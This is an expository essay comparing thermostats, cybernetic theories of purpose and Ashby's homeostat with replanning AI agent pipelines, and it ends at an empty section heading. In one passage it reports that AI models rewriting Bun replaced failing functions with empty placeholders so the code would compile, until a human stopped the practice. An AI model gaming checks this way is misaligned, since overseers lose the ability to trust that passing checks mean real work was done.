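# Degrees of Goal-Directedness, from Thermostats to Replanning AI Agents

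## Why a thermostat and an AI planner are compared at all

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system's behaviour towards some end state or outcome. People ascribe it to animals, companies and machines, and recently to AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These systems pursue their ends in different ways, and philosophers, control engineers and AI researchers disagree about what makes one more goal-directed than another. They also disagree about what a system needs, beyond a tendency towards an end, before it makes sense to say it has a goal.

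The thermostat entered this argument through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed the house thermostat alongside a man reaching for a cigarette. The man wills to pick up the cigarette, not to move particular muscles, and he generally does not know which muscles he is using. Some measure of how far he still is from picking it up regulates his movement. Similarly, an AI program that repairs software until every test passes uses the tests that still fail to guide its work. The thermostat, the man and the program all act on a measure of what remains to be done, but it is difficult to say how much this similarity matters.

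### The thermostat

A thermostat has a sensor, which measures the air temperature, and a controller, which compares the reading with a temperature someone has chosen. Engineers call the chosen temperature the setpoint, and the difference between it and the reading the error. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a thermostat on a cold morning. It is 50°F (10°C) outside, and at six o'clock the setpoint goes up from 55°F to 65°F. The room is now too cold, so the controller opens the furnace's gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the temperature rises. When it is slightly above 65°F, the controller shuts the furnace off and the house cools. When it is slightly below 65°F, the furnace comes on again, and the cycle repeats until the setpoint changes.

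Engineers call a thermostat a closed-loop controller because it acts on a measurement of the temperature it controls. A boiler on a timer is open-loop, since it runs for its set hour however warm the house is. Wiener calls the thermostat's feedback negative because it opposes what the system is already doing, cooling a room that is too warm and warming one that is too cold.

The textbook's cruise control example shows how much feedback helps. One degree of throttle changes the car's speed by 10 miles per hour, and each 1% of uphill slope reduces it by 5. If *r* is the desired speed, *w* the slope in per cent, *u* the throttle angle and *y* the actual speed, then *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*. An open-loop controller sets *u* = *r*/10 without using the speedometer reading, so *y* = *r* − 5*w*, and a car set to 65 does 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle in proportion to the error,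 *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Substituting gives 101*y* = 100*r* − 5*w*, so the same hill slows the car by only 5/101 of a mile per hour, about a twentieth. However, the car runs slightly slow even on the flat, at about 99% of the desired speed.

That controller corrects for hills without representing them, and it would correct for a headwind or a heavy trailer in the same way, by responding to the one number they all affect. This is why such simple devices can look purposeful. But a controller that reacts too strongly overshoots, overcorrects and starts to oscillate. Wiener notes that a badly designed thermostat can send a house's temperature into violent oscillations, which he likens to the tremor of a patient with a damaged cerebellum.

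A basic thermostat has a policy but no world model. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. The thermostat's policy is to turn the furnace on when the room is too cold, turn it off when the room is too warm, and otherwise leave it as it is. A world model is a part of a system that predicts the results of its possible actions. *Reflections on Cybernetics* says the thermostat "knows nothing of the room or of desirable temperatures". Using a distinction from the cybernetician Gordon Pask, the paper separates the householder's purpose *for* the device, a comfortable room, from the purpose *in* the device, which is only to eliminate a difference between two values.

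The two purposes can differ. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from his thermostat. When someone bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and he gets cold in his study.

### The pipeline

The AI planner is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that produces text in response to text. Software around the model can also let it act. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file or run a command, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes language-model agents as typically just models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their surroundings at each step. It distinguishes them from workflows, in which programmers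 set the path in advance.

When a task is too big for one model, an orchestrator, which is a program or model, divides it into steps, assigns them to other models and tools, and collects their results. A plan is a written sequence of these steps with the result each one should produce. If the orchestrator also checks the results and writes a new plan by itself whenever a check fails, the whole system is a replanning pipeline.

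Suppose a developer gives such a pipeline the instruction to make all the tests of a program's login code pass. (A test is a short program that runs one piece of the software and compares what comes out with what ought to.) Twelve tests are failing. The run might go like this:

1. The orchestrator calls the tool that runs the tests and gets back twelve error messages.
2. It writes a plan. Nine failures seem to stem from one faulty function and three from a date in the wrong format, so the function comes first and the date after it.
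3. It hands the function to a worker model, which reads the relevant files and edits them through tool calls.
4. It runs the tests again. Seven of the nine now pass, and the other two fail with a message that did not appear before.
5. The check has failed, since the plan called for nine. The orchestrator reads the new message, drops the rest of the plan and writes another, which now begins with a database setting that nobody had suspected.
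6. The cycle of work, check and replanning continues until a stop condition ends it: all twelve tests pass, or the pipeline has spent its budget.

The run is invented, but commercial products contain its parts. Anthropic documents a command in its programming tool, Claude Code, that takes a condition such as "All tests in test/auth pass" and keeps the model working until the condition holds. After each turn, a separate, smaller model reads the conversation and judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to satisfy. If it is not yet met, the smaller model gives a reason, which guides the next turn. The user can add a limit, such as twenty turns. The smaller model judges only what the working model has put into the conversation and does not run the tests itself, so its information about the program is indirect, like a thermostat's information about the house.

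In a much larger run in May 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had Claude models translate its 535,496 lines of code into Rust and then repair the result until the old tests passed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes loops in which one model proposed a fix, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections, with about 64 models working at the busiest times. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is an insider's account.

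Sumner's run differs from the invented one in an important way. The models repaired the code, but he often decided that the procedure itself needed repair. For most of the eleven days he watched the output himself, and when a loop went wrong he had the model rewrite it. For example, when the models were told to get every part of the program to compile (to pass the language's own checks), they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewing models to reject such workarounds, and the practice stopped within hours.

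An old control engineering joke describes the same failure. In the textbook's version, a supervisor at a nitroglycerin factory tells a new worker to keep a thermometer's reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor later finds the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

### What the two share and where they differ

The parts of the two systems correspond closely. "All twelve tests pass" acts as the setpoint, the test run as the sensor, the list of failures as the error, and the edits as the furnace. If a colleague breaks a working test halfway through, the pipeline responds much as a thermostat does to an open window. Each system ends up near a particular state and works back toward it when disturbed. In the everyday sense, both "try", and an account of goals would be incomplete if it could not explain why people so readily use the word for both.

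It would be missing more if it could not explain the differences.

| | Thermostat | Test-fixing pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Furnace on or furnace off | Any edit the models can write, any command the tools allow |
| Starting points | Any temperature the furnace can overcome | Many kinds of fault, with no guarantee of success |
| Lookahead | None: it acts on the present reading | A plan covers several steps before the first edit |
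| What feedback changes | The next action | The next action, the record of the run and the plan |
| Form of the goal | A number on a dial | A sentence, which the models interpret |
| Ending | Runs for as long as it has power | Ends on success or when the budget runs out |

Control engineers have long been concerned with lookahead, the number of steps of consequences a system evaluates before it acts. The textbook compares simple feedback to driving in thick fog, where the driver sees only the road right in front of the car. A driver who can see the bend ahead steers before any error arises. The pipeline's plan is at least an attempt to look ahead, but a written plan does not show whether anything inside the models predicts consequences well enough to count as a world model.

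An AI planner is more sophisticated than a thermostat, but its goal can be less stable. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that setting until someone changes it, whereas a goal stated in a long conversation can change without anyone changing it, because the software summarizes the earlier part when the conversation grows too long. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes this as goal drift, in which each summary loses some detail, possibly including a requirement for a rare case or an instruction not to do something.

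### What "degrees" could mean

The table makes it hard to place thermostats, AI pipelines and people in that order on a single scale from less to more goal-directed. The pipeline has a far greater variety of means than the thermostat, but the thermostat is steadier, since it can hold a room near its setpoint all winter while a pipeline may run out of budget with two tests still failing. The textbook also mentions newer thermostats that detect whether anyone is at home and learn from the pattern what temperature to aim for. Such a thermostat still has only a furnace to switch, yet it adjusts its own setpoint, whereas the test-fixing pipeline should not adjust the developer's instruction.

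Ranking these three devices on a single scale would require a rule for weighing steadiness, variety of means, and the ability to revise a goal against one another. Without such a rule, "degrees" has to refer to several separate dimensions: how many means a system can use, how many starting points it can succeed from, how far ahead it looks, what it can change in response to feedback, and when it stops. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another.

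Some accounts do not treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For a given system and a given change, either the system would adapt or it would not. The paper also lists rival accounts, including one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose goal-directed systems have self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. Most of these six traits could be present to different degrees.

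People ask whether an AI pipeline is goal-directed because the answer affects whether they should understand and oversee a set of AI services, each with its own small task, as a collection of tools or as one agent. Kenton and colleagues point out that a goal-directed whole can emerge from parts that are not agents, so someone who inspects each part separately could miss it.

One account of goal-directedness treats a goal as a pattern in behaviour that combines persistence (continuing towards an end after a push off course), plasticity (being able to reach that end by different means) and equifinality (reaching it from many starting points). The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described "ultrastable" systems, which change their own rules of response when the present rules fail to keep some vital quantity within limits. Designers of behaviour-based robots argue that purposeful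 behaviour can arise from direct responses to the surroundings, with no inner model of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they carry out trial and error, particularly by whether they can try an action in the head before they try it in the world. Under his intentional stance, a separate proposal, a system has the goals that best predict its behaviour when an observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Kenton and colleagues use a causal test, which considers what the system would do if its actions had other effects.

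## Persistence, plasticity and equifinality: a goal as a pattern in behaviour

An observer can judge whether a system pursues an end by watching its behaviour, without knowing how it works inside or who made it. There is a strong case for defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone. A falcon and a heat-seeking missile have almost nothing in common inside, yet both chase a moving target and correct their course when it turns. If "goal-directed" describes both, it must refer to something they share, and the obvious candidate is the pattern of their movements. An observer can also test that pattern by moving the target or putting an obstacle in the way.

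Explaining a thermostat's goal by what its designer wanted only explains one purpose by another, because an intention is already directed at an end. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives this as the reason a school of twentieth-century philosophers left designers out of their accounts of goals. They held that a machine that came together by accident could still have a goal if it behaved in the right way.

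### The 1943 classification

The school's best-known early paper is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. It proposes to study any object through its inputs and outputs alone, and defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Because that definition covers nearly everything, the paper divides behaviour in two, then keeps dividing one of the halves until it reaches a small class of systems that predict.

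"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only steers energy that stays in the air.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which the paper defines as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defends the idea of purpose by appeal to the experience of voluntary action, as Wiener did again with the man reaching for a cigarette. It also denies that all machines are purposeful.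 A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it moves towards no final condition. A gun may serve a purpose too, but its owner can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, meaning control by the remaining error relative to the goal. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses from its eyes could hardly change the movement once it has begun. It uses signals from the frog to aim but none during the strike, so the strike is classed as non-feedback. The torpedo receives signals from its target all the way. The paper calls only purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback "teleological". This definition was meant to rescue the word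 teleology, which had fallen into discredit because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Control by error does not imply this.

The last division separates feedback systems that predict from those that do not. An amoeba moves towards the source it reacts to, but there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source is going. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction, because the cat has to predict only one path. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, of the target's path and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information about space but not time. The brain may be another limit. The paper suggests that a rat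 or a dog cannot manage the third or fourth order and that humans may reach quite high orders, but it reports no experiment on the question.

The thermostat fits easily into this scheme as active, purposeful and governed by feedback, but not predictive. Most of the scheme consists of yes-or-no questions, and the paper acknowledges that each picks out one feature arbitrarily and that other classifications would serve as well. Only the orders of prediction form a scale, and that scale doesn't measure how far ahead a system predicts. A cat that foresees the mouse's path ten seconds ahead is still making a first-order prediction. The cat's own path doesn't by itself prove that it predicted anything, because a pursuer can also meet its target further along by keeping it at a constant bearing while closing in.

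### From a pattern to a measurement

Later writers tried to state the pattern more exactly. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite took plasticity as the mark of a goal. Different surroundings start different chains of causes in a system, and only some of these chains lead to a given outcome. Braithwaite called the set of conditions that lead to the outcome the variancy, and a wider variancy means more plastic behaviour. A falcon has a wide variancy for catching prey, since it heads for the prey from wherever in the field it starts.

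The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff had added a demand three years earlier. The falcon's turn must suit the rabbit's turn, but it must also be true that if the rabbit had gone the other way, the falcon would have too, and the turn it actually made would have missed. He called such a match a directive correlation and required that neither variable fix the other on its own. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel made a similar demand. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. When disconnected from the engine, the arms can stand at any spread, whatever the engine's speed. No law of nature ties the two together, so the machine must produce the match between them.

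In a closed vessel, the final concentrations of the reactants depend on their initial amounts. In *General System Theory* (1968), the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy argued that an open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings, can reach the same final state from different initial conditions and by different routes. He called this equifinality. Suppose a substance flows into a tank at 10 grams an hour and drains at a rate of one tenth of the content per hour. If *Q* is the amount in the tank, then d*Q*/d*t* = 10 − 0.1*Q*. Inflow and outflow balance at 100 grams, and the tank settles there whether it starts empty or holding 500 grams.

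These authors cut up the ground differently. Nagel's plasticity, for example, covers alternative paths and different starting positions at once. Three separate sets are easier to measure:

- Persistence is the set of disturbances after which the system still reaches or regains the end. A disturbance, in Tugby's definition, is something that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensating change.
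- Plasticity is the set of different means by which the system can reach the end. An experimenter finds it by blocking one means after another.
- Equifinality is the set of starting points from which the system reaches the end in a given time.

For example, a thermostat might turn a furnace on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, with its goal counted as reached when the room is between 19 and 21. The room cools by 0.1 degrees per hour for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and the furnace adds 2.5 degrees per hour while it burns. Running continuously, the furnace can therefore keep the room 2.5/0.1 = 25 degrees warmer than the outside air.

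Varying the weather tests the thermostat's persistence. It holds the room in the band for any outside temperature from −6 to 21 degrees. Below −6 the furnace runs all the time and still can't keep the room warm enough, and above 21 the system has no way to cool the room. Opening a window also disturbs the room's temperature. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room stays in the band if the window raises the rate of heat loss by half, but falls below it, to 17.5 degrees, if the window doubles the rate.

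To test for equifinality, suppose it is 5 degrees outside and the thermostat has six hours. With the furnace on, a room that starts at *T* degrees reaches 30 − (30 − *T*)e^(−0.6) degrees in that time, where e^(−0.6) is about 0.55. A room that starts at 10 degrees therefore reaches 19. A similar calculation for rooms that start too hot gives a maximum starting temperature of 34, so the thermostat succeeds from any start between 10 and 34 degrees.

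A thermostat that controls only a furnace has a plasticity of one, because it has one means of heating the room. If the furnace is blocked, the room cools to 5 degrees. Adding an electric heater as a backup raises the plasticity to two. Plasticity is the least reliable of the three measures, because it depends on what an observer counts as a different means. If a ten-minute burn and an eleven-minute burn count as different, the number has no limit.

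The example also shows that even simple systems can have equifinality. Without the thermostat, a room whose furnace stays on obeys the same kind of equation as the tank, so when it is 5 degrees outside, the room ends at 30 from any starting temperature. But it has almost no persistence, since a ten-degree drop outside lowers the final temperature by ten degrees. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* describes a similar distinction by von Bertalanffy, who held that feedback devices and open systems both counter outside disturbances, but through different causes.

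### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls about and settles at the bottom. If the bowl is 5 centimetres deep, the marble also returns there after any knock that sets it rolling at less than about 0.8 metres per second. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal, though on these two measures it does about as well as the thermostat, insofar as knocks and cold weather are comparable.

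The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that no condition on how a system works will solve it. Nagel saw that if the marble counts as goal-directed, the term applies to nearly every process and no longer distinguishes anything. If the room differs from the marble only because people care where the room's temperature ends up and do not care about the marble, then nothing had a goal before there were people, and a person who did care about the marble would give it one.

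The condition Nagel relied on was independence, and the question is which variables have to be independent of which. Bedau tries six versions.

| Condition | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
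| The restoring forces also work in coordination | Kidneys and muscles, which keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, fail: each responds to the blood alone |
| The restoring forces are independent of the deflecting ones | Most real goal-directed systems fail, since they match one to the other |
| The two are independent, apart from the balance the system itself brings about | The marble passes: shatter the bowl and the balance is gone |
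| The causal link between the two is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if its rubber band stretches with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The fifth version is Nagel's final one, and the case against it is less clear than the cases against the others. Disconnecting a governor from its engine leaves two quantities, arm spread and engine speed, that can each take any value. Shattering the bowl removes the restoring force. A defender of Nagel could therefore say that the bowl never matched two independent things to each other as the governor does.

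The 1943 classification also has an answer, which Bedau does not consider. A marble gets its energy from gravity and whoever knocked it, so its behaviour is passive, and the classification's first division separates passive from active behaviour. This answer is only partial, because a designer can add a power supply, and Bedau's most elaborate pendulum does have an electromagnet powered by a waterfall. Still, the marble and the thermostat do differ in this respect, and an observer can check the difference.

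Bedau's own solution appeals to value. A woodpecker's hunt for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble in a bowl need not benefit anything. If an animal had such a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would have a function and be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau concludes that having a goal differs in kind from merely behaving as if one had a goal, so no amount of added complexity can turn the second into the first.

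If he is right, watching behaviour is not enough, because two marbles that move identically can differ in whether they serve anything. But his view has trouble with a missile that locks on to the ship that fired it. The missile benefits nobody on board, yet it would be odd to deny that it is directed at them. The marble is also less of a problem for an account that allows degrees. Such an account can grant the marble a little goal-directedness and still distinguish it from a falcon, provided the measures score the falcon much higher. Plasticity probably does, but persistence might not, because a marble in a deep enough bowl can be more persistent than a weak furnace.

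### Goals that are never reached

A man who searches his house for keys he left in the car is acting purposefully. Under the 1943 definition, his goal is a certain relation to another object, but the keys are not in the house, and no signal from them can correct his search. Machines can fail as consistently. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that oscillates like Wiener's badly designed thermostat and misses the light. If persistence is measured by counting successes, this machine has none. Tugby asks how such a measure can distinguish a system that has a goal and always fails from one that has no goal.

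Failure also makes it hard to say what the goal is. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. Its crouch fits the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird equally well.

A natural reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, which is true even if no mouse ever comes. The three sets above already rely on statements of this sort, since most of the disturbances in them never happen. But Tugby argues that such statements run into the difficulties philosophers met when they tried to define a glass's fragility by what would happen if someone struck it. Suppose the cat's owner would hold out some salmon, which the cat likes better, whenever a mouse appeared. Then the cat would not chase the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Adding the condition that the cat's state of mind stays the same for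 long enough fixes this case, but it does not help with a bird of prey whose victims cast confusing shadows, so that it always wounds them and never kills. Judged by what the bird would do, its goal would seem to be wounding. Adding "as long as no obstacle intervenes" requires a definition of an obstacle. A list of obstacles would never end, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the statement becomes true of everything.

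Scheffler also raised the opposite problem. The cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that does not make cream the goal of its crouching.

These problems are less serious for measuring goal-directedness than for defining it. An experimenter can block the mousehole or move it to another wall, and a cat that follows the hole is not waiting for cream or birds. Salmon and shadows matter less if the question is how often the cat would succeed. Tugby mentions a similar proposal about dispositions by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in which a thing has a disposition if it would show the result in a suitable proportion of cases. He calls it one of the more promising proposals, though it has critics. Applied to goals, it makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, but it leaves open which cases to count and how to weight them.

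Tugby himself concludes that a system may have a real property of being directed at an end, and that this property may explain what the system would do in various circumstances, rather than the other way round. On this view persistence and plasticity are symptoms of having a goal. They are still the best evidence an observer has, but a system could in principle have the goal without them. Other philosophers hold that an inner representation determines what the goal is, even when the system never reaches it. This account handles the case of the man and his keys but is hard to apply to a thermostat.

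### Taylor's criticism and the 1950 answer

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the definitions in the 1943 paper. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, he observed, then a perfectly still object among moving ones is behaving. He also noted that the paper uses the word "correlation" once, in the definition of a goal, and never explains it. In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, like the hands of a clock. A stone that rolls into a ditch ends up in a definite relation to the ditch, so on that reading the definition excludes very little.

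*Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticism, an answer and a rejoinder in one issue in 1950. In the answer, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that Taylor objected emphatically to nearly everything in their paper but had not said what he thought purpose was. They still maintained that what an object aims at depends on what it does, regardless of who made it or why. As Tugby reports, they pointed out that a weapon's construction could direct it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intention.

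Taylor conceded in his rejoinder that they had cleared up some of the difficulties, and he supplied the missing account. In his view, purposive behaviour comes from an agent's desires and beliefs, including beliefs the agent has never put into words. He also noted that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed nearly the same thesis in 1917, including the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

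The two sides were partly answering different questions. Desire and belief readily explain the case of the man and his keys, because he believes the keys are in the house, but they don't help with an amoeba. Taylor's stronger point was that an observer who calls one result of a machine's behaviour its goal may be relying on knowledge of what people want from such machines. Measurement only partly answers this objection. The sets of disturbances and starting points are facts about the thermostat, but a person has to name the goal before anyone can measure them.

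### Goals as attractors

Recent work replaces the chosen end with a feature of the system's dynamics. In the mathematics of change over time, an attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which a system moves from all the states around it. The states that lead to an attractor form its basin. When it is 5 degrees outside, the thermostat's attractor is the cycle between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, and no person has to name it.

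Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor that lies far from equilibrium, and derives equifinality, plasticity, persistence and negative feedback from this. The system returns to the attractor after any disturbance that leaves it in the same basin. "Far from equilibrium" means that the state lasts only while energy or matter flows through the system. This excludes the marble, which can lie at the bottom of its bowl forever without such a flow, and includes the heated room, which cools when the gas runs out. The definition may admit too much, because the whirlpool over a bathtub drain also needs a constant supply of water, and Bedau gives it as an example of a thing with no interests of its own. Heylighen also requires a "necessary degree of resilience", so whether the whirlpool qualifies depends on how much resilience is necessary.

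*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* requires equifinality and also requires that the direction come from the system itself, unlike that of a leaf blown by the wind. The paper attributes this direction to circular causation, in which a system's outputs return as its inputs. It starts from the cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that maxim, a faulty thermostat that heats a house to 30 degrees would have 30 degrees as its goal, and nobody could call it faulty. Bedau had already raised this objection against any account that accepts every equilibrium as a goal.

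Some philosophers of biology look for a standard of error inside the organism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors in an animal's activity and tie them to how the animal keeps itself going. A movement can then go wrong by failing to serve that upkeep. This standard does not apply to a thermostat, which does nothing to maintain itself. *What does it mean to be an agent?* stays closer to the older account, treating a goal as a stable end state that a system holds by compensating for disturbances, and adds that systems made of partly separate modules hold their end states more robustly. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, offers concepts that biologists can quantify at different scales, from parts to wholes, without drawing a strict line between agents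 and non-agents.

An attractor lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. When the open window doubles the heat loss, the temperature stops cycling around 20 degrees and settles at a new attractor, 17.5. The thermostat keeps applying the same rule, so the furnace burns all night, whereas Ashby's homeostat could change its own settings when they stopped working.

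## Ashby's ultrastable systems: changing the rules when regulation fails

Suppose an installer wires a thermostat backwards, so that it lights the furnace when the room is too warm and shuts it off when the room is too cold. A room that is too warm would keep getting hotter. Cold weather and open windows only make a thermostat's job harder, but reversed wiring makes its rule wrong, and the thermostat cannot change that rule. W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from faults of this kind. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, describes him as a central figure in postwar British cybernetics, especially because his books were popular.

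Ashby's standard example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby wanted to know what sort of mechanism could change behaviour in this way, and why the change is usually for the better.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

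An essential variable is a quantity that must stay within limits for a system to survive or count as working. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006), a set of lecture slides on Ashby's theory, gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples. In this theory, behaviour is adaptive if it helps keep such variables within their limits.

An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. In the fast loop, the system acts on its surroundings, senses the result and acts again, always by the same rules. The slow loop changes the rules. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes the second edition of Ashby's book, which describes the slow loop as working intermittently and "at a much slower order of speed". The slow loop does nothing while certain variables stay inside given limits. When one of them passes a limit, a step-mechanism jumps to a new value, and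 the system then reacts differently. A step-mechanism is any part that holds one value for a time and then changes abruptly, as a fuse does when it blows.

One equation can show how the loops work together. Let *x* be the distance of an essential variable from the middle of its range, and let it change at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *c* × *s* × *x*. The surroundings fix *c*, and *s* is a setting that the slow loop can change. If *c* × *s* is negative, any deviation shrinks. With *c* = 1 and *s* = −0.5 per second, a deviation of 10 degrees falls to 1.4 degrees in four seconds. If someone reverses a connection so that *c* becomes −1, the product becomes positive and the same deviation grows to 45 degrees in three seconds. If 45 degrees is the limit, the slow loop then replaces *s* and keeps trying new values until a positive one brings the variable back to the middle. If half the available values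 are positive, this takes two tries on average. No part of the system measures *c* or works out which sign *s* should have.

### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s to test this reasoning on a real machine. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The four essential variables are the angles by which the magnets have turned from their central positions.

Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The wire picks up a voltage that depends on where the magnet points, and an electronic valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation. Every unit sends its current to all four units, including itself, so four currents act on each magnet through four coils, and their sum turns it. For each current entering a unit, one control sets its direction and another sets how much of it reaches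 the coil. The four units therefore have 32 controls in total.

When Ashby set these controls by hand, some settings made all four magnets move to the centre and resist any push, while others made them swing away faster and faster. Operated this way, the homeostat is an ordinary regulator that may or may not be well adjusted.

The slow loop consists of four stepping switches (uniselectors), one for each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, which put different electrical values into the unit's circuit. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers to avoid choosing good ones himself. Together the switches give 25^4 = 390,625 combinations, although Ashby notes that not all the values differ. When a unit's magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves to the next position about every two to three seconds until the magnet comes back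 inside that limit. Going through every combination at that speed would take between nine and fourteen days.

According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine comes to rest only when it reaches a behaviour that keeps the critical variable within its limits. The homeostat does not compare that behaviour with others, so it keeps the first combination of settings that works, even if a steadier one is only one step away.

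### Reversed connections

Ashby first ran one unit alone, with its output fed back through its stepping switch. He pushed the magnet aside, and it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection between output and input. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved one place, and the new value happened to be stable. After a second reversal, the switch went through three unstable values and stopped at the fourth, which was stable.

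With two units, Ashby set the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand and let a stepping switch set the connection from unit 2 to unit 1. When he reversed his connection, the magnets' deflections grew until the switch reached a value that reversed the other connection. The two reversals cancelled out, and the pair was stable again.

In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more because the new settings depended on the fibre. An ultrastable system adjusts to whatever conditions it meets, including some that an engineer would regard as faults.

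Ashby also trained the machine. Whenever he pushed magnet 1, magnet 2 had to move the opposite way. If it did not, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit. Magnet 2 moved the wrong way on the first two tests, was followed by punishment each time, and moved the right way on the next three. Ashby argued that punishment is part of a feedback loop that happens to run through the trainer, and that a device following the same rule could replace the trainer.

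### From the machine to animals

Similar reversals in animals gave Ashby his best biological evidence. More than thirty years before his book, Marina had cut two muscles of a monkey's eyeball and reattached them crossed, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Sperry crossed the nerves to the arm muscles of spider monkeys, and their arm movements were grossly uncoordinated at first but became essentially normal. Ashby reasoned that, for the cortex, a crossed muscle is no different from a lever rebuilt to work backwards, so whatever corrects for one could correct for the other.

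The resemblance does not show that the mechanism is the same. To make the mechanism fit, Ashby has to assume that losing normal vision or movement excites the monkey's nervous system enough to trigger the slow loop. He also admits there is almost no direct evidence of step-mechanisms in living things.

Ashby uses the example of a frog's heart to argue that step-mechanisms must exist. Suppose a drug slows the heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test on the next. Something must have changed overnight but stayed constant during each day, or the results would not have been regular, so it behaved like a step-mechanism. This is a good argument for abrupt changes somewhere in the frog, but it does not show that an essential variable triggered the change or that the new value arose blindly. Ashby reaches those conclusions by adding the premise that the animal adapts by trial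 and error and tries something new only when something is wrong.

One of Ashby's own examples fits that premise only partly. When irritating particles stream onto *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, it first bends aside, then briefly reverses the current that carries food to its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and finally leaves the tube and swims away. The biologist Jennings, whose account Ashby quotes, observed that it usually bends aside before it reverses the current. The homeostat's switches step through random values, whereas *Stentor* tends to start with the least disruptive responses.

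### The autopilot with its wires crossed

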